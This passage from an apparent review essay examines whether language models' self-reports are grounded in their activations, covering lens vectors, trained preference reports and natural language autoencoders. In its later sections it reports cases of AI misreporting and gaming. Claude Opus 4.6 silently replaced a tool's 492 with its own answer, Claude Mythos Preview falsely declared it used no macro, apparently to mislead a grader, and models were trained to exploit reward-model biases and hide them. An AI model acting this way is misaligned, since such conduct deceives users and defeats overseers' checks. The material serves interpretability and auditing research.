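In the Spanish passage, by contrast, the word "Spanish" was in the lens even while the model continued the text. If the model said it wrote in Spanish because it had noticed the language, the report would be correct about the noticing and its timing. But the swap suggests that the continuation depended on some other representation of the language, which would make the report wrong about the cause.

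This account predicts that a model can more easily give a grounded report of a hidden step such as "spider" than of a routine process such as spacing a line. When asked about a routine process, the model has to work out an answer afresh or repeat what it learned in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of its addition as the column method fits this prediction, though nobody used the lens on that example.

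It isn't always obvious in advance which tasks depend on words the model holds in mind without writing them. The researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with a hidden step, and fell to near zero when the removal covered the most layers. The removal barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could reread them instead of holding them in its activations.

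A model may also leave out something it could report. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by choosing an option it normally rejected, such as one side of a trade-off between animal welfare and cheap food. Immediately after the choice, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than in the controls. In 88% of cases, the model still went on to argue for the option. A user who read only that argument would see no sign of the conflict.

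### Gaps in what the lens can read

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can only identify concepts that fit into a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that reads whole words, but it sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

Swaps also worked much better for some concepts than others. In tests that asked several questions about the same thing, swapping one country for another succeeded in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength, while swapping number words never succeeded. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for those numbers may not match the representations it uses. A word's absence from the lens output is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't thinking of it.

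In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The model may have nothing there that it could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation so far from the output. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. The useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The researchers chose the upper limit by examining their results, and they have no general rule for separating a thought from a word the model is about to write. Even within this range, some lists make no sense to a human reader.

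### The comparison with human consciousness

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel without our awareness, and that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for speech, reasoning and action. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison between brains and language models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic invited. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the original paper's findings in an open model.

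Dehaene and Naccache see several close parallels. The J-space holds reportable content, has limited capacity, and makes the same information available for many purposes. They also point out that human introspection is limited in a similar way, as in the choice blindness experiments.

They had reservations about two of the parallels. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, which is called ignition, and their first draft noted that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model inputs that blended two country names. The activations reflected the blend in early layers but settled on one country or the other from about 38% of the way through the model. The second reservation was about capacity, because 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Further tests with lists of unrelated words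 found only about six present at once, and one or two in any single layer.

Another difference is that the brain sustains its workspace with signals that travel in loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The J-space also has no dedicated units, and the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache nonetheless think a machine with the right functions could be conscious, because they think consciousness consists in those functions. Theories that tie consciousness to biology or physical structure lead to different conclusions, and these experiments cannot test them. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

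When researchers removed the most active lens vectors from some of Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, its accounts of its stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical. So did its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, so its effect on first-person descriptions is not evidence that they report something the model felt.

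### When a model's words vary with its activations

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) used another method to look for a connection between such descriptions and activations. Dadfar asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happened when they processed the question "What are you?" and to invent words for whatever they found. The prompt suggested none of the words Dadfar later counted.

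Llama 3.1 70B often wrote about loops and recursion. In each of 50 runs, Dadfar counted these words and calculated how strongly the size of the activation at one token predicted its size at the next. This quantity is called autocorrelation. Dadfar also had the models use the same kinds of words in 25 texts about other subjects, such as roller coasters. The table gives the correlations for three groups of words:

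| Words and model | Property of the activations | Self-examination | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loop", Llama | Autocorrelation of size | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| "Surge", Llama | Largest size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "Mirror", Qwen2.5-32B | Strength of slow changes in size | 0.62 | −0.09 |

"Surge" varied with the activations whatever the subject, so that link isn't specific to self-examination. "Loop" and "mirror" are more interesting because their correlations vanished in the other texts. But with so few runs, the difference for "loop" (0.44 versus 0.05) could be chance, since a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The difference for "mirror" is much clearer, and its correlation stayed at 0.60 after Dadfar adjusted the measure for text length.

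Even a reliable correlation would not show the direction of influence. A run that repeats itself may contain more words about loops and also produce more uniform activations, without the model detecting any uniformity. The word "pull", which the prompt used for each observation, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the "loop" words did. This suggests the format of the text may explain part of the result.

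Dadfar also added a vector that made Llama's language more introspective. Across 70 pairs of runs with and without it, the model tended to use words like "shimmer" more often when the vector caused a larger increase in the variation in activation size (a correlation of 0.36). Dadfar argues that this completes the causal chain, but the vector could have changed the activations and the vocabulary separately. Dadfar did not intervene in Qwen.

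In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan require a causal link for a report to count as introspective. Researchers could test for this link by changing the autocorrelation while keeping the preceding text fixed, and seeing whether the model became more likely to write "loop".

The results also cannot date any individual report, because Dadfar compared totals for whole runs. The uniform activations in a run may have occurred thousands of tokens away from the word "loop". Dadfar proposes checking whether autocorrelation is higher in the passages where the word appears than elsewhere in the same run.

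## Reports of preferences learned in training

A preference that a model learns in training is stored in its weights and can affect every later conversation, whereas an injected concept or a sum worked out silently exists only in the activations of one conversation. When researchers ask about the preference in a new conversation, the model can draw only on its weights and the new prompt. Researchers can also choose which preference to train, then track the model's choices and reports during training.

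### Preferences made of random numbers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character always chose between things of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, then trained the models on 50 choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data.

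Atkinson and colleagues adopted this design and wrote the rule behind the choices as a utility function:

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the character's weight for attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the attribute's lowest and highest possible values. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The character chooses the option with the higher U.

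One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. With invented numbers, one of his choices might look like this:

| Attribute and range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Adds to U(A) | Adds to U(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40–80 decibels | +100 | 70 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Price, $400–$1,400 | −40 | $900 | $650 | −20 | −10 |
| Capacity, 5–10 kg | −60 | 6 | 9 | −12 | −48 |
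| Cycle, 30–130 minutes | +20 | 80 | 55 | 10 | 5 |
| Warranty, 0–10 years | +50 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | | | 63 | 12 |

Samsa chooses machine A, although it is louder, more expensive, smaller and slower than B and has a shorter warranty. A model that described what people usually want from a washing machine would give the wrong sign for three of his five weights. Across 100 characters with random weights, common sense would be right only about half the time, so it can't explain accurate reports.

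Plunkett and colleagues described two options in a new conversation and asked the model to report, without stating its choice, how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten such reports for each character. The models never saw their own choices, so they could not infer the weights from those choices.

The researchers compared these reports with the weights the models actually used, which can differ from the ones they were meant to learn. They estimated the weights in use from 50 new choices per character with a logistic regression, which finds the weights p̂ᵢ that best fit

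log(P(A) / P(B)) = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference between the two options on attribute i, on the 0-to-1 scale. These are the correlations between reported weights and weights in use:

| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, also trained to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

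Fine-tuning was imperfect (the weights in use correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87), so some ordinary preferences may have survived and made the weights easier to guess. The original models served as a control, and their reports show that these preferences would have helped very little.

A report of five weights contains five claims, and with a correlation of about 0.5, many of them could be wrong. To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples, then tested them on the other half. This raised the correlations to about 0.75, close to the highest they know of for people reporting their own weights, about 0.80.

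The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Because these preferences were not set by random weights, common sense can shape both a model's choice and its report, as when it decides which cereal Jean Valjean would buy.

### When the report becomes accurate

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family so that they could examine the computation. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, again using only choices as training data.

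The largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, already chose well by step 1000 but reported its preferences accurately only by step 3000. Someone who first questioned it at step 3000 might assume that its preferences had just formed, when they had mostly formed at least 2,000 steps earlier.

The date also depends on how the model answers. In these tests, it had to write the weights immediately. When the researchers let it reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, without the early drop. They checked this on only one training run, but the result suggests that the model could work out its preferences before it could state them directly.

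The delay did not appear in a 31-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 4 family, where accurate reports either developed together with the choices or never developed. The Qwen run was also the best of 15 configurations, which the researchers ranked partly by the accuracy of the reports.

The wording of the question raises a different dating problem. The model is asked how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but it has made no decision in that conversation. If it gives noise a weight of 100, the number can correctly describe how it chooses for Samsa in general, even though, read literally, it refers to a decision that never happened.

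### Moving the preference to earlier layers

To find out what changed between steps 1000 and 3000, the researchers removed the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers, starting from either end, and recorded when the choices and reports stopped following the intended weights. The midpoint of this decline came five or six layers earlier in the step-3000 model. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

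A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a preference first enters the computation in a late layer, it may still tip the choice between "A" and "B", but the layers that would put it into words have already run. Atkinson and colleagues propose that reports become accurate once the preference enters early enough for these existing layers to use it. They do not know why the preference moves to earlier layers.

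They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which could not report its preferences accurately after they trained adapters on all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. To check whether this was simply because they had trained fewer weights, they trained only the later layers instead. The correlation between reports and choices was then about zero or negative, so training fewer weights was not enough to make the reports accurate.

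In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation was negative even with ordinary training, so a model that consistently chose quiet machines tended to report a preference for noise. These models still made good choices, which shows that they had learned the preferences. The researchers speculate that the smaller models store preferences only in a late form that interferes with the report, but have no confirmed explanation.

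### Comparing the parts behind the choice and the report

If a choice and a report come from the same stored preference, they should depend on many of the same parts of the model. Atkinson and colleagues used this to test whether a report is grounded.

The researchers froze the step-1000 and step-3000 models and trained pairs of small adapters, one on each model, for a character neither model had seen. Both adapters in a pair had the same training data, settings and starting point. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapted models chose well but only the one built on the step-3000 model reported accurately.

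They then measured how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the output. They turned the adapter up gradually, with β rising from 0 to 1, and calculated

a = average over β of δ · ∂L/∂(βδ)

Here δ is what one part of the adapter adds to the computation, and L measures how far the model's output is from its output with the adapter fully on. Calculating each part's contribution to the choice and to the report gives two lists. Their cosine similarity is close to 1 if the parts contribute in about the same proportions to both.

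The average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not. The most important layer for the report was layer 38 in both groups. For the choice, it was layer 38 in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

These scores only estimate the effect of changing the adapter, so the researchers also changed it directly. They found the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, so something that drives the choice also drives the report.

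The test does not require anyone to read the reported weights or check them against the choices. It would work even if the model wrote its report in an unknown language, though researchers would still need to know which tokens contained the answer. The test could therefore help with claims that nobody can check against behaviour.

The similarity score is not yet a reliable test of individual reports. Scores varied widely among accurate models (a standard deviation of 0.26) and less among inaccurate ones (0.10). In this setting, a score of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence that a model is accurate, but a score of 0.1 could easily come from either group. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right without being grounded.

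All the accurate models were also built on the step-3000 model, so the difference could partly reflect the stage of training instead of the accuracy of the report. Within the step-1000 model alone, similarity correlated only weakly (0.197) with accuracy across 100 characters. The researchers could validate the test only because they knew the true preferences, which consisted of five numbers combined by a simple formula. Nobody has shown that the test works for other kinds of claims, such as one about why a model refused a request.

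### Predicting one's own answers

Another way to look for privileged access is to test whether a model can report more about itself than another model can learn about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

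Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain both results.

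More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that such comparisons must control for how similar the two models are. In their tests of judgements about language, similarity explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. A model very similar to Llama might therefore have predicted it much better than GPT-4o did.

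Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, computing the answer it would give and then reporting the property it was asked about. This fits the model's failure to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write, because it cannot compute a whole review before producing its first token. A model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a user's doubts would make it change its answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

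A simulated answer describes a recent computation. If the model correctly says "u", it has probably just computed "Fuji" in response to the question rather than recalled an earlier computation.

### Training models to explain their computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about what happens inside them, using experiments on the model to determine the correct answers. In one task, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict whether its output would change and, if so, to what. In another task, it had to predict whether removing a line such as "Hint: A" would change its answer to a multiple-choice question.

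| Who explains Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations: fully correct | Removed hint: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although about half of the answers changed. Its explanations therefore missed most of the hint's influence. Training largely corrected this omission.

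In a third task, models described which texts activate a given internal feature, and another model judged the descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features no better than two close relatives did, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B did worse. This supports the idea that part of the advantage comes from having similar activations. In this task and the one with replaced activations, the researchers gave the explaining model the relevant vector as input, so it did not have to retrieve the state itself.

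Li and colleagues always took their correct answers from the model as it was before this training. The training then changes the model, so its first-person explanations describe an earlier version of itself. Even a perfect score would not show whether those explanations are true of the current model.

Training that improves a model's explanations on prompts with planted hints may not improve them as much on ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a training method that improved explanations by 35 percentage points on prompts with hints but by only 2 points on a more general set of questions.

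### One adapter for many models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained each of many copies of Llama-3.3-70B to have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, made the copy state the behaviour it had learned. Afterwards they attached the adapter to models it had never been trained on.

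This design helps with attribution. If the same adapter and the same question produce different reports from two models, the difference must come from the models' own weights or from chance in sampling. The adapter cannot have memorised the behaviour of a model it was not trained on.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess was enough. The adapter correctly described the behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

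The adapter helped larger models more. For behaviours similar to those in training but not included in it, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

The adapter also makes models report behaviours they don't have. These false reports often describe behaviours from the adapter's training, and they were especially common when Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original Llama model. A report can therefore reflect the model's weights or the adapter's bias. Running the adapter on models without the behaviour would show how often it produces the same report by default, as sham trials do for injections.

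Some correct reports left out part of what the model had learned. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, most of them reported that they complied with harmful requests but never mentioned the code. The researchers point out that the names of the codes appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models had never learned to produce those names themselves.

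Very small adapters also worked fairly well. Adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in Qwen3-14B. A fixed vector can't contain the details of each model's behaviour, so the models must already have had much of that information available. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out an existing ability, but don't claim the result is introspection in Binder's sense.

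### A current state or a stored fact?

An accurate report of a learned preference could still come from a memory separate from the preference. Training on Samsa's choices might teach a model to prefer loud washing machines and also to memorize the fact "Samsa likes noise", which it repeats without using the preference. If later training changed the model's choices but not the memorized fact, the report would be out of date.

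Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, describe how an intervention can change a state and also produce an accurate report of it without the report depending on the state. Fine-tuning is especially prone to this problem because it alters many weights at once. Plunkett and colleagues therefore do not claim that their models introspect, and Singh and colleagues also note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge.

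A model fine-tuned to take risks often describes itself as risk-seeking. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple mechanism behind many results of this kind: fine-tuning in effect adds a constant vector that pushes the model towards a general concept. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, likewise reproduced nearly all of a learned behaviour's effect with a single vector.

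Lindsey takes the risk-taking result as a sign that a model's knowledge of its tendencies comes partly from introspective mechanisms like those in the injection experiments. But a vector for risk could make the model choose risky options and separately make the word "risk" more likely in its self-description. The report would then depend on the altered state even though the model had registered nothing about its choices, as in Lindsey's example of stimulation that makes a model say "love".

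This explanation works less well for Samsa, because a constant push towards one concept would not by itself give the model five different random numbers for each of 100 characters. The model needs information specific to each character, and the experiments by Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the choice and the report use some of the same information.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a fixed memory of its old answers, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often. *Introspective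 Coupling* (2026) likewise found that a model's explanations followed changes in its behaviour even when the answers used to train those explanations stayed fixed.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less self-knowledge when they asked about broader tendencies. They tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks, asking, for example, how often a model would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves.

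Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some of these predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model could describe how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the kind of fact being predicted matters. A model can compute its answer to a single prompt while it processes a question about that prompt. But no single pass represents how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations, so training can at best teach it that frequency as a stored fact.

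Samsa's weight for noise lies between these cases. It describes many choices, but it could also be active each time the model compares two washing machines, including when it only has to report its weights. The delay between steps 1000 and 3000 doesn't show whether the report comes from the preference itself or from a separately stored fact, because a separate fact could take longer to learn. A more direct test would be to train the step-3000 model on new choices for Samsa with the weight for noise reversed, and ask for a report at every stage. If the report comes from the preference that drives the choices, the two should reverse together. A report that kept the old sign after the choices had changed would more likely come from a stored fact.

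## Translating activations into text, and an ignored tool result

Training a model to explain itself also changes it, so its explanations may describe an earlier version. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a second one to translate its activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents such a method. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result and reported its own answer instead. The translated activations help to date and attribute that answer, but a translation is itself a report, and parts of it are often false.

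### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is an activation and the code is a short passage of English. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study.

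The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces the placeholder's starting vector with a scaled copy of the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. It does not receive the conversation that the activation came from.

The reconstructor turns the snippets back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one the original activation came from. After it processes the text, a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

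Training minimises the squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

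Plain copies of the model could not learn this from scratch. The verbalizer had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to 60% to 80%, with a penalty when the verbalizer drifted from readable English.

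The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to make sense to a person, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A second report with its own errors

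If a translation describes the model as planning to deceive a user, that description may come from the activation. It may also come from the verbalizer's general knowledge, its prompt, or the warm start, in which a different model guessed what a language model might be thinking. An investigator therefore has to attribute both the original model's report and the verbalizer's, and a false statement in the translation does not mean that the original model represented anything false.

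Dating is easier because the researchers choose which layer and token to translate. But as with a probe, this only shows that the information was present at that point, and it may have formed earlier.

Errors in the translated text can be specific. When the researchers translated Opus 4.6's activations in the middle of a rhyming couplet, the text referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt.

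### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed in tests that it sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

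The number 491 is the right answer, so a user who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. But the user had asked for a calculation by the tool, and the reply implies that the tool returned 491. Unlike the programs o3 claimed to have run, this tool did run, so anyone who read its log would see the mismatch, though not where 491 came from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations across the conversation and then built an attribution graph for the final answer. The two methods support different parts of the account:

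| What happened in the model | Date | Translations | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked out 491 itself | While it read the problem, before the tool call | Describe an answer calculated in advance | Shows features for "ends with 91" active across the problem |
| It took the reported figure from that stored answer | When it wrote the answer | Describe the model returning to the stored answer | Shows more attention to the stored answer than to the tool's 492 |
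| It registered the mismatch | Only at the token with the misreported figure | Mention deception and an incorrect result | Does not address this |

The early date for 491 is fairly secure. The model was still reading the user's problem at that point, so Han and colleagues' objection that a readable answer may only be the next word hardly applies. The graph also links the early answer to the final one, although the graph only estimates causes. Researchers could test the link directly by suppressing the "ends with 91" features and checking whether the model then reports 492.

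The third row is less certain. Because the words about deception appear only at the reported figure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on such words being absent at earlier tokens, and translations can miss things. In another test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, yet the suspicion did not appear in the translations of the tokens right next to that remark.

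The instructions about hidden outputs might also have encouraged talk of deception. Repeating the conversation with a tool that correctly returns 491 would help separate these possibilities. If the translation at the final figure still mentioned deception, its wording would be weak evidence about the mismatch.

### A script that denied using a macro

In a second case, Claude Mythos Preview made a false statement that anyone could check. During training, it had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway, and set "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script.

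The script alone shows that the declaration is false. The translations also suggest a motive, which appears nowhere in the model's visible output. They describe the model reasoning about a grader that would score its work, and treating the variable as a way to mislead that grader. Unlike the evidence that the declaration is false, the evidence for this motive depends on the verbalizer having described the activation correctly.

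Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same kind of reasoning in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The translations described the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward and suspecting that it was being tested. Here, the researchers could check part of the description by changing the description itself.

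### Editing the translation to change the output

The reconstructor makes such a check possible because it can turn any text into an activation, even text that researchers have edited. The researchers first tried this on a couplet that mentions a carrot and then a hungry rabbit. Anthropic had previously found the same kind of planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break before the second line, the translation of Opus 4.6's activation already mentioned a rabbit.

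The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then reconstructed an activation from each version of the text. They used the difference between the reconstructions, R(edited) − R(original), as a steering direction and added it to the original activation, as in concept injection, but only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", about equally often. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half. Some of the other endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

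The result is evidence that a state at the line break influences the rhyme, which supports the early date. It is weaker evidence that the translation was complete. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. This may be because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement, made at the layer where Anthropic had earlier located the planning, consistently produced "mouse".

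A vector built from text about a mouse might also just make the word "mouse" more likely. The reward experiment avoids this problem because the edit concerned the reward, while its effect appeared in the choice of number. The researchers changed statements that even numbers were rewarded to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. However, the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered it, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

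### Which parts of a translation to trust

To find out how often translations are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each translation into claims that could be checked against the text, then judged each claim.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, a translation might get the subject right but name a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Most false claims were related to the text.

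True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers translated each of the last ten tokens of a passage and counted how many of the translations contained a given claim. The same verbalizer produced all ten, so recurrence is not independent confirmation. If the verbalizer often defaulted to one guess, as Qwen does to "apple", it could repeat the same mistake.

In a third test, the researchers deleted individual claims from a translation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences varied a lot between passages, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

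All three results concern claims about the input. The researchers had no correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking, and these may be wrong more or less often than claims about the input. One translation can contain both "the text is about Korean history" and "the model is trying to mislead a grader", but the study measured reliability only for the first kind of claim.

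A theme that recurs across translations can still lead researchers to evidence outside them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the reply and before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

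### The activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge?

A translation, like a self-report, can be correct without having come from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in two older translation methods that don't use a reconstructor. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has no special training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

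The researchers tested LIT and Patchscopes on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and compared both methods with a model that received only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. Success on this test therefore does not require access to activations.

They then fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people and asked the verbalizer about them. When an invented person's country fitted their name, LIT identified it 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries, LIT was right 3% of the time, and with made-up countries it was never right. The 72% seems to come mostly from the verbalizer guessing countries from names. The failures are harder to interpret, because in a related test a simple probe on the activations did about as well as the verbalizers, so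 the facts may not have been easy to read from the activations.

In the reverse experiment, which is more telling, only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people. A faithful translation of the other model's activations could not have contained those facts, yet LIT gave the verbalizer's facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

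Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, but the problem could be harder to detect there because the verbalizer begins as a copy of the model it describes. Anthropic's main auditing experiment, for example, used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed biases in the systems that score models during training. The model learned to exploit those biases and to hide this. An AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, and some translations named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer started from the same altered model, so it had learned about the study too.

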